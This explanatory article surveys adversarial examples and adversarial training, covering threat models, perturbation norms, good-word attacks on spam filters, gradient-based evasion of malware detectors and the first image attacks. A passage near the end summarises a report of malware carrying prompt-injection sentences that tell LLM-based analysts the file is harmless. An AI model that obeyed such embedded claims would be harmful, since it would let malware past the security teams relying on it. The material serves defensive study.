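# Adversarial examples and adversarial training in machine learning

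## What an adversarial example is and how an attacker is described

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The model itself is unchanged. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe a typical case in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field. The vision system of the iCub, a small humanoid robot, sorts pictures into 28 kinds of object. Adding faint noise to a picture of laundry detergent changes the system's answer to "cup", though a person still sees detergent.

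Adversarial training is the best-known remedy. The developer makes worst-case inputs against the current version of the model, trains the model on them with their correct labels, and repeats. (Writers on generative adversarial networks use the same phrase for a training method with a built-in adversary and nobody under attack.)

Adversarial examples matter partly for security, since a spammer profits when a filter lets spam through. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two further reasons to study them, which apply even without an attacker. First, a deliberate search may well find a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, while a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Second, models that rival people on ordinary photographs do far worse than people on adversarially altered ones, which suggests that the models make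 decisions in a quite different way.

### The classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a colour image, and returns a score for each of several classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The function also contains adjustable numbers called weights, written θ.

The loss measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives that class a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. Training means finding weights that make the total loss over the training data small.

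This works on new data only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, an assumption that *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) states explicitly. An attacker has no reason to draw inputs from that distribution.

Developers lower the loss using a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight or input value increases slightly. During training, the developer holds the data fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker with a copy of the finished model instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the *input*, and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The same software computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a neural network already has the main tool for attacking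 one.

A toy model shows the difference between changing the inputs, as an attacker does, and changing the weights, as a developer does. The model has two inputs and computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, where a positive score means "cup" and a negative one means "detergent". The input (1, 2) scores −1, and we assume "detergent" is the right answer. The slopes of the score with respect to the inputs are the weights, 3 and −2, so the attacker raises x₁ by 0.25 and lowers x₂ by 0.25. This increases the score to 0.25 and changes the answer to "cup". The slopes with respect to the weights are the inputs, 1 and 2. To make the score more negative, the developer subtracts a tenth of each slope from the corresponding weight, which gives weights of 2.9 and −2.2 and a score of −1.5.

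In a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so an attacker may have to recompute it many times while modifying an input, but the principle is the same. Biggio and Roli explain that the gradient points in the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest.

### How big is a change?

The change that the attacker adds is the perturbation, written δ, so the altered input is x + δ. An attacker with no limits could simply replace the detergent with a real photograph of a cup, and nobody would call the answer "cup" a mistake. Hence the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make. To state one, you need a way of measuring size, called a norm. Two are standard for images:

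- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to eight steps.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the attacker changes every one of them by exactly 8/255, the L2 distance is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2. The same L2 distance is enough to turn a black patch of seven by seven pixels completely white. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out the patch, while an L2 budget of 12.2 allows both the patch and the small change to every number.

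A budget is almost meaningless without its norm, and comparing figures across norms can mislead. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, sets budgets of 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. An attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on a picture of that size moves it an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times what the L2 budget permits, even though 0.5 is the larger figure. Neither budget contains the other, since the L2 budget also permits changing one number in the image by 0.5, which the L∞ budget forbids.

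Norm limits are also more a convention for images than a rule that attackers must follow. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malware author can change a program as much as they like, as long as it still does its harm and gets past the detector.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

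**Goal.** In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, as with the detergent that had to be classified as a cup. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as C(x′) ≠ y and the targeted goal as C(x′) = y\*, where C is the classifier, x′ the adversarial example, y the true class and y\* the class the attacker chose. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so an attacker can never do worse by dropping the target. With only two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. The direction of the error still matters, since a malware author wants malware to pass as harmless and gains little when harmless software is flagged as malware.

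**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute input gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just the predicted label. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The attacker can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft an adversarial example, and send that example to the target. The example often works there too, which is called transfer.

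Many "grey-box" arrangements lie between the two, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who cannot even query the model. Biggio and Roli are sceptical of describing any attacker as having zero knowledge. They seem right, because anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

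Researchers who test a defence mostly assume a white-box attacker, even though few real attackers have that much access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse doesn't follow. Full knowledge includes knowledge of the defence, so the attacker can design an attack specifically for it. This is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one nearly worthless.

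An attacker's **capability** includes the budget and the stage at which the attacker acts. Evasion attacks change the inputs to a trained model without altering its training data. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the training process so that the resulting model is faulty. The attacks in the cases that follow are evasion attacks.

Papers also often assume, without stating it, that the attacker is capable of setting the model's input numbers directly. Someone who edits an image file can do this, but someone who has to work through a camera, or alter a program that must still run, has much less control.

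### How the scheme developed

Researchers had already fooled spam filters when Barreno and colleagues, in 2006, proposed the first general map of such attacks. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, software that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. They described an attack along three axes:

- *Influence*: a causative attack alters the training, and an exploratory attack leaves the training alone and probes the trained system.
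- *Specificity*: a targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set of them, and an indiscriminate attack takes whatever it can get.
- *Security violation*: an integrity attack gets hostile traffic through as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

Causative attacks are now called poisoning attacks, and evasion is a type of exploratory integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues discussed what an attacker might find out, and followed the standard practice of assuming that the learning algorithm was public, but they did not classify attacks by what the attacker knows.

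Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, added an explicit threat model and described attack and defense as a game in which both sides make moves and each error carries a penalty. They also gave an example of every type of attack. In one causative attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the filter an innocent message made of the same words in another order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so once it learns to pass the first, it will pass the second. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, then added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which attackers use a model's responses to extract confidential information.

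Biggio and Roli made the attacker's knowledge a separate dimension. They divide it into four items (the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights) and define white-, grey- and black-box attackers by which of these the attacker has. They also write the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the permitted change that best serves the goal, given what the attacker knows. Their scheme can therefore be used to construct attacks as well as classify them. This approach assumes that the attacker behaves rationally, as *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) states explicitly.

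The word "targeted" has been used in two ways. Barreno and colleagues used it for an attacker who cares about particular *inputs*, while later work on images uses it for an attacker who wants a particular wrong *answer*. Biggio and Roli distinguish the two by keeping the old meaning and calling the newer one "error-specific". In most of the literature, though, "targeted" now means that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

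The current reference is the March 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Vassilev and colleagues. It keeps availability, integrity and privacy as the attacker's possible goals, and the white-, grey- and black-box levels of knowledge. It lists six attacker capabilities, including query access and control of the training data, test inputs or source code. The larger addition is a separate branch for generative AI, with a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. For example, a language model that explains how to build a weapon may be giving an accurate answer, but it counts as a failure because the owner had prohibited that answer. Earlier schemes were built around misclassified traffic and spam, and had no natural place for this kind of failure.

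### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget.

For budgets of the kind above, checking every allowed perturbation is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the number of inputs for which the model is robust, because a successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining inputs.

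Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly, attack A fools it on 30 of them, and attack B fools it on a different 30. Its robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but 40% against an adversary who tries both. The choice of attack can change the measured accuracy by much more than this. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the input gradient, because many defences stop it almost perfectly but fail against stronger attacks. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, three of which use gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

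The top model in the CIFAR-10 ranking in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy applies only to that budget and that series of attacks. An extra attack lowered it to 66.56%, and changing the budget would change it too. At a budget of zero, it equals the clean accuracy. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy.

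Testing a defence at only one small budget can also make it look better than it is. In the iCub experiments, Biggio and Roli tried a classifier that rejects any input too far from its training examples. It helped against small perturbations but did nothing useful against larger ones, and it caused some extra errors on unaltered pictures. Biggio and Roli, like Carlini and colleagues, therefore ask for the whole curve of results against budget, along with the accuracy on unaltered inputs. Results also cannot be safely ranked across different threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, rules out direct comparison of success rates between attackers with different goals or powers.

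Researchers still disagree about which budget is right. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch AutoAttack's images almost every time. The complaint about realism is fair, but AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test. A model that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, though passing shows only that it can withstand those changes.

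## Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were altering their messages to get past learned filters before researchers studied the practice. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that the first statistical filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words into their emails and breaking up incriminating words with punctuation. Developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers came up with new ones.

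A spammer wants a filter to deliver a message it would otherwise block. Spammers rarely know the filter's weights, and often they can't tell whether a message arrived. But they can change the message without any norm bound, as long as it stays readable, still sells the product, and doesn't take too much effort to rewrite.

### Adding innocent words

Many filters of the time used naive Bayes, a method based on counting words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), show that such a filter comes down to a threshold and one weight per word:

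weight = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that appears in 2% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail gets a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4. A word with those percentages reversed gets −1.4. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. The method is called "naive" because it weighs each word without considering the words around it.

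Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores 3 or more, and a spam message scores 5. The spammer knows some innocent words with a weight of −1 each. Adding three of them lowers the score to 2, so the message gets through. The recipient reads the same offer with three odd words at the bottom.

In an October 2025 keynote lecture, Biggio gave an example that combines two tricks. An investment spam email that begins "Start 2007 with a bang!" scores 6 on a filter with a threshold of zero. Replacing a letter with a digit in both "start" and "bang" removes their weights of 2 and 1. Adding the word "campus", which has a weight of −4, lowers the score to −1.

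The filter applies the same weights to every message, so a spammer who finds a word with a large negative weight can use it in every spam sent to that filter. If a filter had no negative weights, adding words could never lower a message's score. But such a filter could not use any evidence that a message is legitimate, and spammers could still evade it by misspelling words that raise the score.

The programmer Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian filters, argued in December 2002 that spammers couldn't find the right words to fool a filter, because the most innocent words in someone's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ from one recipient to the next. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts this argument in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, along with his own attempt to get around it, which he had presented at a spam conference at MIT in 2004.

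Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a naive Bayes spam filter from his own project. He first added random words to a short spam, with no feedback on what got through, and POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. He then got feedback by putting a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the email. Whenever a message got through, he used its random words to train a second Bayesian filter, which learned which words made POPFile more likely to classify a message as legitimate. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam through.

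He called this attack impractical. Few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one person, and an email program that doesn't load remote images cuts off the feedback. But the effort per victim is lower when many people share a filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), point out that the attack might be worthwhile against a large group with a single filter configuration, such as the staff of a company.

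In a February 2004 mailing-list discussion titled *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming also reported testing an easier way to find personal words. He collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and his filter treated around 40% of them as purely innocent. This worked less well than the 10,000 messages, but it needed no feedback. Graham was right that the best words differ between people, but wrong that spammers can't find them.

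Adding generic words to spam can also get it past some filters. Wittel and Wu took one short spam and made 1,000 altered copies for each number of added words. With 100 common English words added, the SpamBayes filter classified 943 of the 1,000 copies as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. Another filter, CRM114, caught every copy for every number of added words they tried. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little, since it still passed 735 copies. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test emails had almost no header information, which most real filters rely on heavily.

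(Graham-Cumming calls all of this "poisoning". In current terms, adding words to get a message delivered is evasion. His 2006 article also tests a poisoning attack in the current sense, which dilutes the filter's statistics with junk spam. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered.)

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues replaced trial and error with calculation by modelling filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, each with its own gains and losses. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 for each spam that gets through and loses 1 for each word added. The filter gains 1 for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocks, because people mind losing real mail far more than seeing an occasional advertisement.

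The spammer's best move is the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the least effort. If even that takes more effort than the gain is worth, the spammer leaves the message alone. When some changes take more effort than others, finding the best set is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most value into a limited space. It's hard to solve exactly, but Dalvi and colleagues give an approximate method that is fast enough in practice. When every word takes the same effort, the spammer adds the most innocent words first.

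The filter can then anticipate this move. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which original spams a calculating spammer would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

This works because making only the changes needed to evade the filter leaves evidence of tampering. A message is suspicious if it contains a sales pitch and just enough innocent words to fall below the spam threshold, so that removing any one of them would get it blocked.

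They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. At the mildest penalty for blocking real mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer added words, ordinary naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, that filter missed 164 and ordinary naive Bayes missed 408.

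The adversary-aware filter also made fewer mistakes on legitimate mail. Ordinary naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages, and the new filter blocked none when the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a rational spammer rarely sends obvious spam without disguising it, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be a legitimate one that happens to contain words common in spam.

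These figures assume that each side knows all the other's costs, that the spammer knows every probability in the original filter, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. The last one matters most because it means that the filter faced no adaptive attack. The result of 93 missed spams is therefore for a case in which the defender makes the last move.

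Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter in each one. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer's preferred innocent words appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter no longer classed them as innocent. The spammer then switched to other words, and as the old ones disappeared from spam, the filter classed them as innocent again. The adversary-aware filter never defeated the spammer outright, but it did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

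### The price of a good word

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of full knowledge and measured how many words an attacker has to add to each message to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. They set both filters to wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that was partly due to users' labelling mistakes.

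Some of the attacks used no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. Adding the most frequent words in ordinary English worked, but it took about 850 words at best and more than 2,000 at worst. Words that are common in public English text but rare in a public archive of spam worked better. With the best such list, the attack took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

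These last two figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it is. Lowd and Meek tried word lists from four sources of English text, and the list that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. With the list from news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use.

With feedback from the filter, the attacker can find words that are certain to work. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks. The attacker changes the first into the second one word at a time, sending each version to the filter, until a single word change causes a version to be blocked. The filter only just blocks this version. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight.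 A longer version of the procedure also ranks the good words by strength, by adding a spammy word to the message and checking which good words outweigh it.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages sent) | Maximum entropy: words added (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

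The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat once the attacker had feedback. On ordinary mail, it let through 31% less spam, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. Its weights made it vulnerable, since its strongest innocent word could cover 63% of the distance between the median blocked spam and the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected an even stronger penalty to help further but make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

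Whether tens of thousands of test messages are worth sending depends on the scale of the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. They added up to 100 good words to each spam message in a set of 5,000 messages, then added the set to the training data with the correct labels and extra weight. Before retraining, the attack using the first good words found had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much altered spam as they had originally blocked unaltered spam, and they blocked slightly more unaltered spam than before.

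This is close to adversarial training but stops after one round. The spammer in the test still used words chosen against the old filter, and nobody searched for new ones against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. The alternating game of Dalvi and colleagues suggests that old words may eventually become useful again.

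Spammers also began to put their message inside an attached picture in 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, because a text filter couldn't read it there. Developers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers added noise to the pictures to confuse it. A perturbation budget counted in words doesn't cover these attacks.

### Malicious PDF files and the gradient

Malware authors have less freedom than spammers because a program with a wrong instruction may crash, while a person can still read a misspelled word. Researchers came to favour PDF files as a subject because they can carry malicious code and their structure allows small, controlled changes. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) calls them one of the field's major case studies.

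Early attacks on PDF malware detectors used rules of thumb that worked against linear models, but nonlinear models at first seemed like they might be safe. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov, who had built a detector based on the structure of PDF files, reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on 50% of malicious files against a linear classifier but only 0.025% against a nonlinear one. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation hid the features from the attacker.

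Their nonlinear classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial kernel. This kind of model scores a file by comparing it with training files. Each training file that the model has kept casts a vote for "malicious" or "harmless", and the vote counts for less the further away that file is:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

In this formula, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a harmless one, αᵢ is the file's weight, γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance, and b is a constant. A positive score means "malicious". The attacker cannot tell from any single weight which keyword to add, because a keyword's effect depends on everything else in the file. But the function is smooth, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly at any point.

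Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that they had first presented in 2013, did exactly this. (Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors.) The attacker starts from a malicious file x and looks for a change δ that solves:

minimise g(x + δ) − (λ/n) Σ k((x + δ − bᵢ)/h), with the size of δ at most ε

The first term is the detector's score, which the attacker wants to push below zero. The second term measures how close the altered file is to n known harmless files b₁, …, bₙ. The function k increases with the similarity between two files, h sets how close they must be to count as similar, and λ sets the weight of this term. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the whole expression, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and returns to the permitted limits if the step went outside them.

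The attack includes the closeness term because the score alone can be a poor guide. With γ = 1, the influence of a training file is about 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. Far from all the training files, the score is almost flat, so its gradient gives the attacker little direction. A low score there is also unreliable, because the training set contains no similar files and another detector might well give a different answer. Pulling the file towards regions where harmless files are common avoids both problems, but making it resemble a harmless file may take more changes than just crossing the boundary.

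For PDF files, the features were counts of keywords that describe the objects in a file, and the attacker was further limited to increasing these counts. Objects in a PDF refer to one another, so deleting one may break the document or disable the attack it carries. Adding an object that nothing else uses is much safer. The good-word attack has the same limit, except that the attacker adds innocent words instead of keywords.

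The experiment used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the internet. One attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The other knew the features and the type of model but had neither its weights nor its training data, and so trained a substitute on 100 files and attacked that. For each, the test measured how many malicious files escaped as the number of added keywords grew, with the detector set to flag 1% of harmless files by mistake. Biggio and colleagues concluded that such detectors "can be easily evaded", and the attack worked against nonlinear SVMs and neural networks under limited knowledge as well. The robustness that Šrndić and Laskov had seen was a failure of the attack they had used. In 2014 they used the gradient method themselves to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. (The 2013 paper also attacked pictures of handwritten digits,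 which belong with the image classifiers.)

Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004, because Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that small changes to an email defeat a linear spam filter. They wrote partly to correct the many papers that start the history in 2014 with deep networks. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* dates it to 2013, calling the work of Biggio and colleagues the first demonstration of "optimization-based evasion attacks". Taken literally, that is too strong, since Dalvi and colleagues had already written the spammer's choice as an optimisation problem and solved it. More precisely, 2004 saw the first published adversarial examples against learned classifiers, though spammers had attacked filters earlier, and 2013 saw the first *gradient-based* evasion of nonlinear classifiers. Biggio's own timeline in the 2025 lecture divides the credit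 in much the same way.

### From a list of features to a working file

A detector first turns a file z, such as a PDF, into a list of features φ(z), such as keyword counts, and then classifies the list. A gradient attack on the features produces a new list x′, but the attacker needs a file whose features are x′. Such a file may not exist, or the only ones that do may no longer work.

Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real files the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) gives four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still behave as before, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before classification.

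They also describe side effects. To give an app one feature that is typical of harmless apps, an attacker may have to insert a whole piece of working code, which brings other features with it. Some of these may lower the score further and others may raise it. The attacker therefore can't pick features one at a time, as a spammer picks words, and has to search over changes to the actual program and check the score each time.

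Experiments suggest that this mostly changes how attackers search, rather than making attacks much harder. Pierazzi and colleagues worked with 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They automatically altered malicious apps to evade a well-known detector, which took a few minutes per app on average.

When a detector reads a program's raw bytes, any list of bytes that the attacker finds is already a file, but most changes would break the program. Biggio describes attacks on MalConv, a deep network of this kind for Windows programs. The attacks altered only a few padding bytes, which the program doesn't use. In later work that didn't use gradients, he and his colleagues inserted material from harmless programs and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations and varies them again. With at most a few hundred queries per file, the altered programs evaded several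 machine-learning detectors and, to the researchers' surprise, some commercial antivirus products.

Biggio and Roli point out that adding code that never executes does not change the output of a detector that runs the program and monitors its behavior.

### Training detectors to withstand attack

Lowd and Meek found that a filter with a few very large weights is easy to beat. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis and colleagues (2017) used this finding to develop a training method for Android malware detectors. They started from Drebin, a linear detector that looks for features such as permissions and suspicious function calls in an app's code.

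Adversarial training is a min-max problem, in which the developer chooses weights w to make the loss small while an imagined attacker chooses changes δ to make it large. For a deep network the developer has to run an attack to find the worst δ. For a linear detector the answer is a formula. If the attacker may change the features by at most k in total, the greatest possible effect on the score is

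max |w · δ| = k × max |wᵢ|

because the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. (With features that are either present or absent, the attacker can change each one only once and has to move on to the next largest.) The developer can therefore leave out the altered apps and simply limit the largest weight during training.

If a malicious app scores 6 above the detector's threshold and the attacker can change three features with a weight of 2 each, those three changes remove the whole margin. If no weight is larger than 0.5, the attacker must change at least twelve features. Limiting the weights forces the detector to spread its evidence over many features, so that no small group of them determines the classification.

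The study used about 5,600 malicious and 121,000 harmless apps, training on 30,000 at a time and averaging the results over ten runs. Biggio reports that limiting the largest weight worked best against attackers who change only a few features, but it slightly lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware. Lowd and Meek had predicted this drop, which occurs because some features are much more informative than others and the limit stops the detector from using them fully.

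Hardening the detector helped only to a limited extent. Pierazzi and colleagues altered apps so that they evaded both the hardened detector and the original one. The hardening makes the attacker change more features, but someone who can insert whole pieces of code into an app changes many features at once. A limit on the number of changed features therefore described that attacker's abilities poorly.

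The same approach may work better where attackers have fewer options. In a lecture, Biggio describes a 2025 study of a firewall that protects websites from hostile database commands typed into their forms. Robust training raised the firewall's robustness against altered commands from 40% to more than 90%. Biggio suggests that securing a model on its own may help where inputs have few dimensions and attackers face tight constraints.

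### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice rely on simple tricks and knowledge of their target, while much of the research studies elaborate mathematical attacks that few real attackers would bother with.

Wittel and Wu wrote in 2004 that spammers adopt a new method only if they expect the gain to exceed the effort. Most spammers at the time attacked the step in which a filter splits a message into words, rather than the filter's statistics.

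The best recent evidence on malware is Fetterman's (2026) *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Security teams now often extract the text from a suspicious file and give it to a language model for an initial assessment. Some malware authors have responded by adding sentences meant for the model, such as a claim that the program is harmless. Talos collected 84 such samples from four malware families, dating from January 2025 to July 2026.

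Attackers can write such a sentence without computing a gradient. The earliest example was a short comment in a script, and over the following 15 months Talos found it copied word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. The attackers probably had no access to the models they hoped to fool, and may not have known which models those were. Even the best methods worked in only about 35% of Talos's test runs, but a comment takes almost no effort to add, so a low success rate may be good enough.

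These files fit the definition of an adversarial example and resemble the spam of 2004. The attacker adds material that doesn't affect how the malware works, hoping the model will count it as evidence of innocence. Fetterman points out that the sentences have to be in plain text for a model to read them, so defenders can search for them. Once they do, an assurance that a file is harmless becomes a reason to suspect it, much as an overused good word comes to look like spam. He advises building analysis tools that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

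This supports Apruzzese and colleagues, but the absence of known files optimised against a detector's score is weak evidence that there are none. Talos found these samples by searching for natural language addressed to AI systems, and that search can't find such a file. The file might contain nothing more noticeable than some unused bytes, and if the attack worked, the detector would have passed it.

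The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" also depends partly on how much effort an attack takes, which can change. Pierazzi and colleagues needed only minutes per app in 2020. The attacks that got past commercial antivirus products needed no gradients, only the ability to submit files and see the verdicts, and an attacker who can query a detector a few hundred times may not need them either. The claim is a fair description of the attacks that defenders have caught, but it is a poor reason to skip testing against attackers who do compute gradients.

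## Image classifiers fooled by small changes, 2013 and 2014

The work on deep image classifiers began with no attacker in mind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to know what such networks learn (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They expected a good network to give the same answer for two pictures that look the same to a person, but they were able to change the answer for every picture they tried by making alterations that are hard to see. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

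In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues extended the attack to large networks trained on photographs. In today's terms, their attack was white-box and targeted, and they could set every pixel value directly.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues set no perturbation budget. For a picture x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change that works:

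minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The condition C(x + δ) = l is awkward because the answer jumps from one class to another and gives no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with the loss for class l, which falls smoothly as the network gives l more probability:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with the same limits on x + δ

The constant c sets the penalty on the size of the change. If c is too large, the change is too small to alter the classifier's answer, and if c is too small, the change is larger than necessary. The researchers therefore searched over values of c, solving the problem each time with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. For a deep network this gives only an approximate solution, so a smaller change may exist.

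One target was AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Szegedy and colleagues published a random selection of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet classified as "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

They also attacked six models trained on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Changes with a typical size of 0.06 to 0.14 per pixel reduced each model's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 makes the digits barely legible, yet about half of them were still classified correctly, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

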